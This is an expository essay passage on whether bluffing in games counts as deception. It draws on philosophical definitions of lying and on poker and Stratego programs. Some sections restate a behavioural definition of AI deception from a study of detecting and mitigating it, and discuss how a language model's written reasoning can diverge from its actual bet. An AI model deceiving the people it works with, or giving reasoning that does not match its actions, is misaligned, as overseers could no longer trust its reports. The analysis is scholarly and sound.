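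The same compromise is possible without a false signal. Terrestrial and amphibious females could reveal their types half the time and send a shared signal the other half, while aquatic females always revealed theirs. The average payoffs would be the same, and none of the signals would make the male's probabilities less accurate. Davis describes mixtures of this kind in his *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021). The example is therefore a stronger objection to Skyrms, who would still count the shared signal as misinformation, than to Fallis and Lewis.

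The compromise is also unstable. If males followed the signal, terrestrial and amphibious females would do better by always signalling "beach". Martínez acknowledges that only the two extreme arrangements can be equilibria, so something else would have to sustain the compromise.

He also concludes from those extremes that if the females manipulate the males by hiding their types, then the males manipulate the females in the other equilibrium by refusing to go to the beach. A receiver can't deceive a sender, but he can use his control over the action as she uses her control over the information. Davis accepts this symmetry, but still wants to distinguish signals designed to help a receiver understand the world from signals designed to control his decisions. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks because doctors need them more.

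None of this offers Ann much of a defence. Because the one-bet game is zero-sum, she and Bob have no joint gain to divide.

### Deception as mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte (2023) argue in *Deception as Mimicry* that definitions based on signalling games leave out what matters most. The players in these games need only payoffs and strategies, so the models usually don't include how a receiver represents the world. Some deception doesn't involve signals at all. A stick insect resembles a twig, but the twig sends no signal for the insect to copy.

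Artiga and Paternotte define a trait as deceptive if its function is to give the receiver a false representation of the world, the same one a model would produce, by partly copying that model. The predator's flash copies a mate's flash, and its function is to make the male represent a mate that isn't there. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also resemble each other, but both taste unpleasant, so a bird that avoids either has made no mistake that matters. Their resemblance only stops the bird from telling them apart, which Artiga and Paternotte class as hiding the truth.

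The definition doesn't mention benefit, and functions may come from human intentions as well as natural selection, so the definition covers lies as well as firefly signals. It also covers double bluffs, in which a speaker tells the truth to someone she expects to disbelieve it.

A bluff at cards is harder to classify. Ann's bet with a weak hand looks exactly like her bet with a strong one, so it is a copy. But either bet leaves Bob thinking there is a 3/4 chance that her hand is strong, and it isn't obvious that this is a false representation. Artiga and Paternotte suggest in a footnote that raising the probability of a false representation might be enough for deception, but they leave the matter to a fuller account. If it is enough, the bluff probably deceives Bob. The bluff's function is also uncertain, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive for bluffing is best served when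 Bob calls and sees the weak hand.

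## The view that deception requires intent, and what a game's rules permit

On the traditional account, deception depends on the deceiver's purpose. A card player usually has one when she bets, whereas a firefly probably has none when it flashes. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson gives much the same definition in *Bluffing and Deception* (2015).

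### Trying to deceive and succeeding

The definition excludes misleading someone by accident. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books. Many philosophers think deception must be intentional, so they would say she misled Paul without deceiving him.

Deception also has to succeed. Mahon retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, believes that his comrade is hiding with relatives. He tells his guards that the man is in the cemetery, which by chance is true. Ibbieta has lied, but he hasn't deceived the guards about where his comrade is.

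A poker bluff can succeed even when the opponent's belief about who is ahead is true. In the version of poker with numbers from 0 to 100, where the higher number wins, suppose Ann bets with a 5 and Bob folds a 3. Ann was almost sure she was behind and hoped Bob would think she was ahead. He did, but because he was right, she had only attempted to deceive him about who was ahead.

A person can deceive without saying anything, as in Immanuel Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive by telling the truth, as when a traveller who is going to Pinsk says so, expecting a suspicious acquaintance to conclude that he is going to Minsk. A bet on a weak hand can therefore be deception, as long as the player intends it to produce a false belief.

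### Secrets and omissions

In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published a broader classification. They distinguished causing a person's error from merely allowing it, and they distinguished false beliefs from missing true ones. The examples here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| The person gains or keeps a false belief | Wearing a wedding ring when unmarried | Saying nothing when someone believes a report that your boss resigned for his health, though you know the company forced him out |
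| The person loses or never gains a true belief | Hiding part of a newspaper so that someone won't read about a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan called all four deception, and didn't require any of them to be intentional. Mahon doubts that the bottom row counts as deception. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and keeping a person ignorant isn't the same as deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan admitted that Augustine and Aquinas didn't call hiding the truth deception.

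Mahon's objection gives a way to distinguish keeping a secret from deceiving by omission. Someone who keeps a secret leaves another person without some piece of knowledge, while someone who deceives by omission lets them go on believing something false that speaking up would have corrected. The philosopher Joseph Ellin makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, where he says that withholding information is deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

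By this standard, the manager who hides bad news about her firm keeps a secret but doesn't deceive buyers who understand why managers stay silent, because they know that they don't know what her firm is worth. A naive buyer might assume that a silent manager has no news and offer $500,000 for a firm worth $100,000. If she sees his mistake and takes the money, she deceives him by omission.

Ann is also just keeping a secret when she tosses coins in the first of Aumann and Maschler's games. The same is true when she checks with the king in Kuhn's game, if her strategy is to check with every card, although Sobel classes that check as deceptive when Bob holds the queen. Her check doesn't change Bob's estimate of her card, and he has no false belief for her to correct.

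In *Lying and omissions*, though, Fallis points out that silence may be a lie rather than an omission where people can take it as a communication. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror failed to raise his hand in answer to questions. The court treated this as a negative statement and found him guilty of perjury.

### What a bluffer intends

When Ann bets on a weak hand in the one-bet game, she might intend Bob to believe that her hand is strong. She might intend only to make him fold. Or she might have no intention about how Bob responds to this bet, because she is following a strategy that works over many hands.

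If Ann understands the game, she knows that Bob would always call if her bet didn't raise his estimate from 1/2 to 3/4. She therefore intends that rise, because people intend the means to their ends as well as the ends themselves. She doesn't want the false belief for its own sake, and would be just as pleased if Bob folded because he had a train to catch.

Her intention is different when at least three quarters of her possible hands are strong. She then bets with every hand, and Bob folds because of what he already believed. She can intend him to fold without intending to give him a false belief, although she takes advantage of his ignorance.

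Suppose Ann rolls a die whenever she has a weak hand and bets if it shows a 1 or a 2. If someone asks why she bluffed, she can truthfully answer that she rolled one of those numbers. This explains why she bluffed on this hand instead of another, but not what she was trying to achieve by bluffing. A tax inspector who chooses firms by lottery is still looking for errors when she opens the books. Similarly, once Ann has bet a weak hand, she has good reason to want her opponent to fold.

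If Bob already knows how often a player bluffs, she gains more on every bluff when he folds than when he calls, because catching her teaches him nothing about her strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive, the wish for a reputation for bluffing, may make a player glad to be caught by an opponent who doesn't yet know how often she bluffs.

It is less obvious that Ann can intend a fold she doesn't expect, since Bob folds to only one bluff in three when the bet is 1 chip. Some philosophers hold that you can't intend to do what you don't expect to succeed at, a principle that Mahon cites from Fallis's work on lying. If they are right, Ann merely hopes for a fold when she bets 1 chip, but she could intend one when she bets 10 and Bob folds five times in six. This principle seems too strict, because a footballer who shoots from the halfway line intends to score even though she knows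 that such shots usually miss.

### Whether a raised probability is a false belief

Ann can intend to raise Bob's estimate of the probability that her hand is strong without expecting to convince him. But the traditional definition requires a false belief, and if Bob assigns a probability of 3/4 to her hand being strong, he doesn't obviously believe that it is. He might say he thinks her hand is probably strong, which would be a sensible summary of his evidence.

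On one approach, a person believes something when they assign it a probability above some threshold, say 80%. When strong and weak hands are equally common, a bet of half a chip raises Bob's estimate of the chance that his opponent has a strong hand to 83%, so a bluff of that size would give him a false belief. A bluff of 1 chip raises it to 75% and a bluff of 10 chips to 55%, so neither would. It would be strange if a player could avoid deceiving her opponent just by betting more.

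Ordinary cases suggest that deception doesn't require full belief in a falsehood. Suppose a dealer has painted a fake Rembrandt and persuades a buyer that there is a 40% chance it is genuine, which is enough to make the asking price look like a bargain. The buyer still thinks the painting is probably a fake, but the dealer has deceived him. In an example from Krstic (2021), a gambler whose wife has found his betting tickets denies that he was gambling, perhaps hoping only to make her slightly less confident of what she already knows.

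These examples give good reason to count a deliberately raised probability as enough for deception. They don't settle whether Ann deceives Bob, because the buyer, unlike Bob, is also wrong about the other party's strategy. Anyone who thinks knowing the strategy rules out deception can accept that deception comes in degrees and still deny that Ann deceives Bob.

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

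It is hard to tell what a person intends, and harder with a computer program. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition and applies it to two small games.

They represent a game as a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows show how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect each other and what each player observes. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

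1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

T *believes* a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. S *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome gives S sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. We can check this by asking whether S would be content with the alternative policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If so, S was acting to bring the outcome about.

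In the first game, S is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

When a weak S defends, T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong. T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong, and S doesn't share that belief. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so S defends in order to prevent an attack. All three clauses hold, and Sahbane and colleagues conclude that S deceives T.

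Yet T learns nothing from the defence. Both types of S defend, which makes this a pooling equilibrium, so T's probability that S is strong is 90% before and after. The weak S withholds information without sending a false signal. By the test that separated secrets from omissions, it isn't clear that T is mistaken about anything, since T is right that 90% of the opponents it faces are strong. The behavioural definition treats acting on what is probable as believing that it is true.

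The second game is a clearer example of deception. S sends T one of the numbers 0, 1 or 2, and T then tries to guess the true number, which is equally likely to be any of the three. S usually wants T to guess correctly, and reports the true number. One time in ten, S gains more if T guesses one too high (with 0 following 2), so it reports that number instead. T does best to trust every report. When S misreports, T's probability for the true number falls from 1/3 to 1/10, so the report is a false signal as well as deception by the three clauses.

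The one-bet game is more awkward, because Bob randomises. When he folds to a bet, he acts as though he had seen a strong hand, and he would have called if he had seen a weak one. When he calls, the reverse is true. The definition of belief therefore gives these results:

| What happens | Share of deals | Bob's probability for "strong" | What he believes, judged by his behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
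| Ann bluffs and Bob folds | 1/18 | 3/4 | Strong (false) |
| Ann bluffs and Bob calls | 1/9 | 3/4 | Weak (true) |
| Ann bets a strong hand and Bob folds | 1/6 | 3/4 | Strong (true) |
| Ann bets a strong hand and Bob calls | 1/3 | 3/4 | Weak (false) |

Bob's estimate is the same in every row, and what he "believes" depends only on his own coin toss. The first two rows still fit the way card players talk, because they would say that a bluff fooled Bob if he folded but not if he called.

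The clause about intention also causes trouble. Suppose Bob were certain to fold whenever Ann bet. She would win 1 chip by betting a weak hand and lose 1 by checking, so she would bluff with every weak hand rather than go back to betting only on strong ones. Taken literally, the test then implies that she doesn't bluff in order to make him fold, which is plainly wrong.

The clause is hard to apply here because Bob can fold only after a bet, whereas T in the first game could hold back whatever S did. If we suppose instead that Ann would win the pot even if she checked, she would be content to check, and the clause gives the expected answer. On that reading, she deceives Bob in one deal in 18, when she bluffs and he folds. Sobel would say she deceives him in one deal in six, and Kartik and colleagues would say she never does.

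### Bluffing in poker and in business

Bluffing is legal in poker, and few people blame a player for it. Albert Carr claimed the same freedom for business in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. According to *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* (Kirkpatrick, 2002), Carr thought that the ethics of business are those of a game, particularly poker, and that they allow bluffing and telling less than the whole truth even though private morality condemns both. According to a course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, he also made the factual claims that many business people accept such practices and that those who refuse to use them put themselves at a serious disadvantage.

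Lee (2006), in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, reduces Carr's argument to two premises: bluffing is permissible in poker, and running a business is like playing poker. Lee then asks what makes bluffing permissible in poker and whether business shares that feature. Poker players choose to play, know that others may bluff, and can leave the table. This is a better answer than bluffing being common or profitable, which can't be the reason because marking cards could be both. Two large firms negotiating a merger may be in much the same position as poker players, but a family buying its first house may not be.

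In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) gives the example of a house seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price she will accept, when she would take $80,000. Carson argues that this typically isn't a lie, although standard definitions count it as one because she deliberately makes a false statement and means to deceive.

His later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, explains why. A speaker lies only if she *warrants* what she says, which means that she promises or guarantees, at least implicitly, that it is true. Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this, and each knows that the other knows. Because neither warrants claims about a final price, their misstatements are not lies.

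This defence is much narrower than Carr's because it depends on what two particular people know about each other, and it fails if the buyer takes the seller at her word. *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) argues that moral duties depend on trust that others will follow the same rules, so a negotiator with no grounds for that trust has a weaker duty to be candid.

Chisholm and Feehan thought a speaker can lie only if she believes her listener is justified in taking her to be sincere. Carson objected that a notorious liar could then never lie to people who distrust him. Mahon replies that the same seems to follow from Carson's own definition, because a notorious liar can't guarantee anything to such people. The philosopher Roy Sorensen takes the opposite view and calls the negotiator's claim a bald-faced lie.

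Carson's definition of deception doesn't mention warrants, so a seller who convinces a trusting buyer that $90,000 is her limit, when she would accept less, has deceived him even if her statement isn't a lie. Two cynical negotiators may give each other false figures without either being deceived.

### When a false statement is a lie

Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, also makes lying depend on the setting, but through a norm instead of a guarantee. Under his definition, you lie to someone if you state something you believe to be false and you believe the norm "Do not make statements that you believe to be false" is in force. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed this norm as one of several that make ordinary conversation work.

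A man lies if he falsely says at a party that he is the Prince of Denmark in order to impress a woman. He doesn't lie when he says the same words on stage while playing the part, because a performance suspends the norm of truthfulness, as a wink can for a single sentence.

The norm has to be a norm of conversation, so other reasons for telling the truth don't count. Fallis imagines a maniac in the audience of an improvised play who threatens to shoot any performer who says something false. The threat gives the performers an excellent reason to tell the truth, but those who say false things as part of the play still aren't lying.

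A bet isn't a statement, so a silent bluff can't be a lie on this account. But suppose Ann says "my hand is strong" as she bets on a weak one. If she believes that players at her table treat such remarks as part of the game, the norm is suspended and she isn't lying. She would be lying if she said it to a friend who had stopped playing and asked about her hand, because the norm would apply again.

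The definition depends on what the speaker believes about the setting, so it could excuse Carr's business people too easily. Under this definition, a seller who sincerely thinks that nobody expects the truth in a negotiation isn't lying, even if her customer does expect it. Fallis discusses a similar case, in which an adult tells a tall tale to young children who take it seriously. For readers who think this is lying, he suggests requiring only that the speaker believes her audience thinks the norm is in force. A seller who knew that her customer trusted her to tell the truth would then be lying, whatever she believed about the conventions of her trade.

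Fallis later revised the definition because of irony. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that Brutus is an honourable man. He believes this is false and knows that the norm is in force, but he wants the crowd to understand the opposite. One of the revised versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a liar to intend to violate the norm by communicating something false. Another requires only the intention to communicate something false. Ann's remark at the table is still not a lie under the first version, but it may be one under the second, which doesn't mention the norm.

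Philosophers usually test such definitions against their own judgments, but the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked other people for theirs in a 1981 study that Sobel summarises. They wrote eight stories covering every combination of three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Subjects judged whether each statement was a lie and how confident they were that others would agree.

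All three elements made a difference. The four stories that people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. Coleman and Kay ranked the elements by comparing stories that differed in exactly two of them. In a passage quoted on the linguistics blog hellog (2016), they report that the speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity.

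One of their stories separates lying from deception. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She says he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Her answer has only one of the three elements, the intention to deceive. Ann's silent bluff has at most the same one, since a bet is neither true nor false. The study is therefore a reason to expect that people wouldn't call the bluff a lie, but it doesn't show whether they would call it deception.

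Arico and Fallis later surveyed ordinary speakers about bald-faced lies, and about false statements in which the speaker adds something that cancels any guarantee of truth. These cases are closer to Carson's cynical negotiators than to Ann's bet. Neither survey was about bluffs in games.

### Whether consent removes the deception

A poker player accepts the risk of bluffs when he sits down. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist, thought that this kind of consent could stop a false statement from being a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that the listener can give up this right. He extended this to presumed consent, as when a man comforts a sick friend with a false story.

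Some words apply to an act only if the person affected hasn't consented to it. Taking a bicycle with the owner's permission isn't stealing, even if it looks like theft to an onlooker. If deception works the same way, Ann never deceives Bob, because he consented by deciding to play.

"Deceive" doesn't seem to be one of these words. People pay to see a magician because they want him to deceive them about where the coin is, and their consent doesn't make the trick any less a deception. Consent also has no effect of its own on what Bob believes. If he plays willingly and knows that the rules allow bluffing, but wrongly thinks that Ann never bluffs, each of her bluffs leaves him certain of something false, even though he has consented to it. If a kidnapper forces him to play, and he knows exactly how often Ann bluffs, a bet still raises his estimate to 3/4 without his consent, as it does in the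 ordinary game.

Consent and knowledge of the strategy are easy to confuse because they usually come together. Someone who agrees to play poker normally learns that people bluff at it. Only this knowledge protects him from error, but because he has agreed to the risk of being bluffed, a bluff doesn't wrong him, whether or not it deceives him.

Chisholm and Feehan's view of lying helps explain why a bluff seems innocent. They wrote that "lying, unlike the other types of deception, is essentially a breach of faith". A liar asks her listener to trust her and then betrays that trust. Ann doesn't ask Bob to trust her when she bets, and he would be foolish to. So even if her bet deceives him, it doesn't betray his trust as a lie would.

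A game permits only the tactics its players have agreed to face. Bob agrees to face bluffs but not marked cards, and he would rightly object to both if Ann had told him that nobody in their game may bet on a weak hand. A first-time house buyer who has never heard that sellers misstate their lowest price is in the same position, because he hasn't agreed to play Carr's game and may not know it exists.

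## Programs that learn to bluff

A person who bets on a weak hand usually has some idea of how her opponent will interpret the bet, so it is hard to tell whether the bluff depends on that idea. Programmers can test this by building a player that has no such idea and seeing whether it still bluffs. One of the simplest methods, *regret matching*, stores a running total for each action and nothing about anyone's beliefs or aims.

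### Regret matching in the one-bet game

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the method in 2000, and Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit it with a revolution in how computers play bluffing games. In each round, a player takes four steps:

1. Work out what each action would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix.
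2. Subtract what the player's own mix earned. The difference is the action's regret for that round, which is positive if the action would have done better.
3. Add it to the action's running total.
4. In the next round, play the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, and don't play the others. If no total is positive, play every action equally often.

Suppose two such programs play as Ann and Bob in the one-bet game, and both start by choosing each action half the time. In the first round, Ann earns 1.5 chips by betting a strong hand and 1 by checking it, so she bets all her strong hands from then on.

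Her weak hands take longer. Bob calls half of her bets in the first round, so a bluff loses half a chip on average, while a check loses a whole one. Her even mix loses 0.75, which gives betting a regret of +0.25 and checking a regret of −0.25. Bob's first round also favours boldness. Ann's bets have come equally from strong and weak hands, so calling breaks even and folding loses a chip. In the second round Ann therefore bluffs with every weak hand and Bob calls every bet:

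| Round | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Average result of a bluff | Ann's totals afterwards (bet, check) | Bob's totals afterwards (call, fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | always | always | −2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, −1.25 |
| 3 | 1/4 | always | −2 | −0.5, 1 | 0.25, −1.125 |
| 4 | never | always | −2 | −1.5, 1 | 0.25, −0.625 |

(Ann's totals are for her weak hands. Bob's are averages over all deals, including those in which she checks.)

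Bluffing wins Ann chips at first because Bob folds half the time, but it stops working as soon as he calls every bet. Ann then stops bluffing. Bob is slow to start folding in response, because calling did so well in round 2 that folding has a large negative total to make up. His calling rate falls to 40% in round 7 and zero in round 8. Each bluff would now win a chip, and in round 10 Ann starts bluffing again, with 57% of her weak hands.

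The two programs continue to chase each other in this way, but their averages over all the rounds behave better:

| Rounds played | Ann's average bluffing rate | Bob's average calling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 59% |
| 20 | 53% | 70% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 29% | 67% |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 67% |

A player who used Ann's average strategy after 100 rounds would win at least 0.29 chips per hand whatever Bob did, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium.

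The averages approach 1/3 and 2/3 because regret matching limits regret. A player's total regret can grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If Ann's average bluffing rate stayed well above 1/3, Bob would have to call almost every bet to avoid building up regret, and Ann would then build up regret for not checking. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) give the general result in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that when two regret-minimising programs play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach its equilibria.

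Bob's program keeps a total for calling, which adds up the chips won from weak hands and lost to strong ones, in the proportions in which Ann bets them. This leads to the same decisions as Bayes's rule, although the program stores no beliefs and never calculates that a bet means a strong hand three times in four.

Real poker players act several times in a hand. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, keeps separate totals at every information set and applies regret matching to each. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that information set if the player always chose the actions that lead there. Bob's totals above are weighted this way, since a round in which Ann rarely bets counts for less. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at every information set keeps it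 low for the whole game. But the method needs a table of totals, and Perolat and colleagues put the largest game anyone had handled this way at about 10¹⁴ information sets.

### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit Texas hold'em has far more positions than that. Players bet as much as they like on two private cards each and up to five shared ones. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play the two-player version. Their paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explains that the program first solved a smaller, simplified game, which gave it a detailed plan for the early betting. When a hand reached its later stages, the program worked out a finer plan for that specific situation.

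Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. The big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes, was $100. The program finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. Its makers gave a p-value of 0.0002 in a question-and-answer session that The Winnower (2017) reproduced.

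Some of Libratus's bluffs surprised people. According to Nautilus, it sometimes answered a raise by raising again with weak cards. Sandholm said he would teach his ten-year-old daughter not to do that, but that it turned out to be a good move because "it helps to catch bluffs". An opponent who had raised with nothing might then fold.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) followed with Pluribus, which played six-player hold'em. It learned its basic strategy by playing copies of itself for eight days on one server, which cost about $144. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it, and the copies won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both margins are statistically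 significant, but less certain than Libratus's.

Before Pluribus acts, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then plays the action for the hand it has. A bluff is thus part of a plan that covers all those hands. To make the plan, Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand. Opponents who understood its strategy would use the same probabilities to estimate its cards, so Pluribus contains something like a model of its opponents' beliefs. But a program can bluff without such a model, as regret matching in the one-bet game shows.

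Brown told Popular Science in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the program is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable". The magazine added that bluffing is a strategy for the program, not a lie. But unpredictability only partly explains bluffing, because a coin toss is also unpredictable and sends no false signal.

### Playing the equilibrium or playing the opponent

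Pluribus never adapts to the people at the table. Libratus studied its opponents' play during the match, but it did so to fix potential weaknesses in its own strategy, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017). A different kind of program would look for weaknesses in its opponents' strategies instead.

If Bob folds too often in the one-bet game, Ann can exploit this only by bluffing above the equilibrium rate, which he can punish if he notices. Regret matching will find this exploiting strategy if Bob's play is fixed. If he always calls with probability one half, then in every round betting a weak hand does better than checking, so Ann's program bluffs with every weak hand from the second round onwards. Regret matching approaches equilibrium only when both players learn.

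In larger games, a player using an equilibrium strategy can profit from opponents' mistakes without looking for them. A player who folds the king in Kuhn's poker gives chips away to almost any opponent. Brown and Sandholm add that existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games, and usually make the program exploitable in turn. They also report that people learned to beat programs that had defeated top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, perhaps because the training methods didn't guarantee that the programs would approach an equilibrium. Pluribus lacks that guarantee too, because the guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games.

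The distinction matters for Kartik and colleagues' definition, under which deception requires an opponent who is wrong about the strategy. A program that approximates equilibrium doesn't need Bob to make that error, but one that bluffs more than the equilibrium rate because he folds too often does.

### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Most pieces have a rank, and when two meet, both players see what they are and the lower rank leaves the board. A Spy, the weakest piece that can move, beats the 10 if it attacks first. Each side can set up its pieces in about 10⁶⁶ ways, while Perolat and colleagues count about a thousand possible combinations of cards for a pair of hold'em players.

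Perolat and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built DeepNash to play Stratego without searching ahead or explicitly modelling what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. A neural network takes in what the player can see and the last 40 moves, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It learned by playing against itself.

Programs that learn this way tend to cycle between strategies, as Ann and Bob did. DeepNash's training reduces the cycling by penalising a player for favouring an action more than a reference strategy does. Learning in this modified game approaches a single resting point, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues demonstrate it on matching pennies, starting with a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time. After one pass, one player shows heads 90% of the time and the other 26%, and further passes bring both towards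 50%. In theory, unlike regret matching, this method doesn't need to average over earlier rounds.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in both the site's annual and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate concealment with a match in which DeepNash could have captured an opponent's 6 with its 9. DeepNash gave the capture zero probability, and they suggest that keeping the 9's rank secret was worth more than taking the 6. If an opponent would have expected a 9 to attack, holding back could also have made a high rank seem less likely. It would then have falsely signalled weakness as well as hidden the piece's rank.

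The example of a bluff is clearer. DeepNash used an unidentified Scout (rank 2) to chase an 8, as a player might do with the 10. The opponent led the Scout next to his Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it. Perolat and colleagues infer from his moves that he thought the Scout was probably the 10. Whether the chase would have misled someone who knew DeepNash's strategy depends on how often the program chases an 8 with each kind of piece, and one match isn't enough to establish that.

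The DeepNash researchers warn that they describe such behaviour as a human observer might naturally interpret it, "including terms like 'deception' and 'bluffing'". According to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, they also caution that these words might refer to mental states that DeepNash can't have.

### Stratego programs since DeepNash

A much stronger program, Ataraxos, appeared in 2025. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested it against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

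Niemeijer had three weeks and a cash incentive to find a weakness, and Sokota and colleagues had told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play. This resembles a partial announcement test, because he could learn how the program tended to play from its games, but nobody gave him its probabilities. His poor results are good evidence that its play is hard to exploit, but they don't prove that it is close to equilibrium.

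Ataraxos also trains by playing itself. It starts with large learning steps and highly random play, and reduces both over time. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning, and was often easy to exploit. The training cost a few thousand dollars, and its main stage used roughly a five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash.

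Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. A second network, trained on the program's own games, generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, assuming that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. The program plays out each candidate move from many of these guesses, up to 40 moves ahead, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that do best. The guesses don't cover what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces.

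Sokota and colleagues used the same design for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and which they judge to need more bluffing and more "sandbagging", a player's word for slow-play. Their program won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each been world champion twice. Searchless programs have also continued to improve. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one trained for an online war game with hidden information. It topped all ten weekly rankings in two months of public play and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

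### Language models at poker

Unlike these programs, language models can say why they bet, and several recent studies have tested them at poker. *PokerBench* (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation on 11,000 poker situations and found that all of them fell short of optimal play, though further training helped. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that language models still lost to traditional poker algorithms.

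Language models can also be poor at detecting bluffs. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and bid on how many times a digit appears across all the players' hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program trained for this game, against OpenAI's o3 model, and Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands. The language model followed a fixed rule based on probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. It therefore made the same mistake as the naive employer, and a bluff that exploited it would count as deception even according to Kartik and colleagues. Since o3 is now an old model, the result may not hold for its successors.

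The written reasoning of such models seems to be a way to find out what they intend. *Poker Arena* (2026) uses it to separate deliberate bluffs from accidental ones, which look the same in a record of bets. A model that misreads its cards may bet a weak hand believing it is strong. A second language model reads the player's reasoning and judges whether it shows awareness that the hand was weak. Models score higher if they bluff at suitable moments and state that they intend to bluff.

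However, a player can know that her hand is weak without aiming to mislead, as when she copies her bets from a table of optimal play. The judge's question rules out accidental bluffs, but it doesn't show whether the player meant the opponent to believe anything.

There are also reasons to doubt that what a model writes explains its bet. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* identifies a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model reasons its way to one action but takes another. The study's remedy, ToolPoker, has the model consult an outside poker solver and then write explanations in the style of a professional. This improves its play, but if the model writes that it is betting to make the opponent fold, the solver's calculation explains the bet better than that sentence does.

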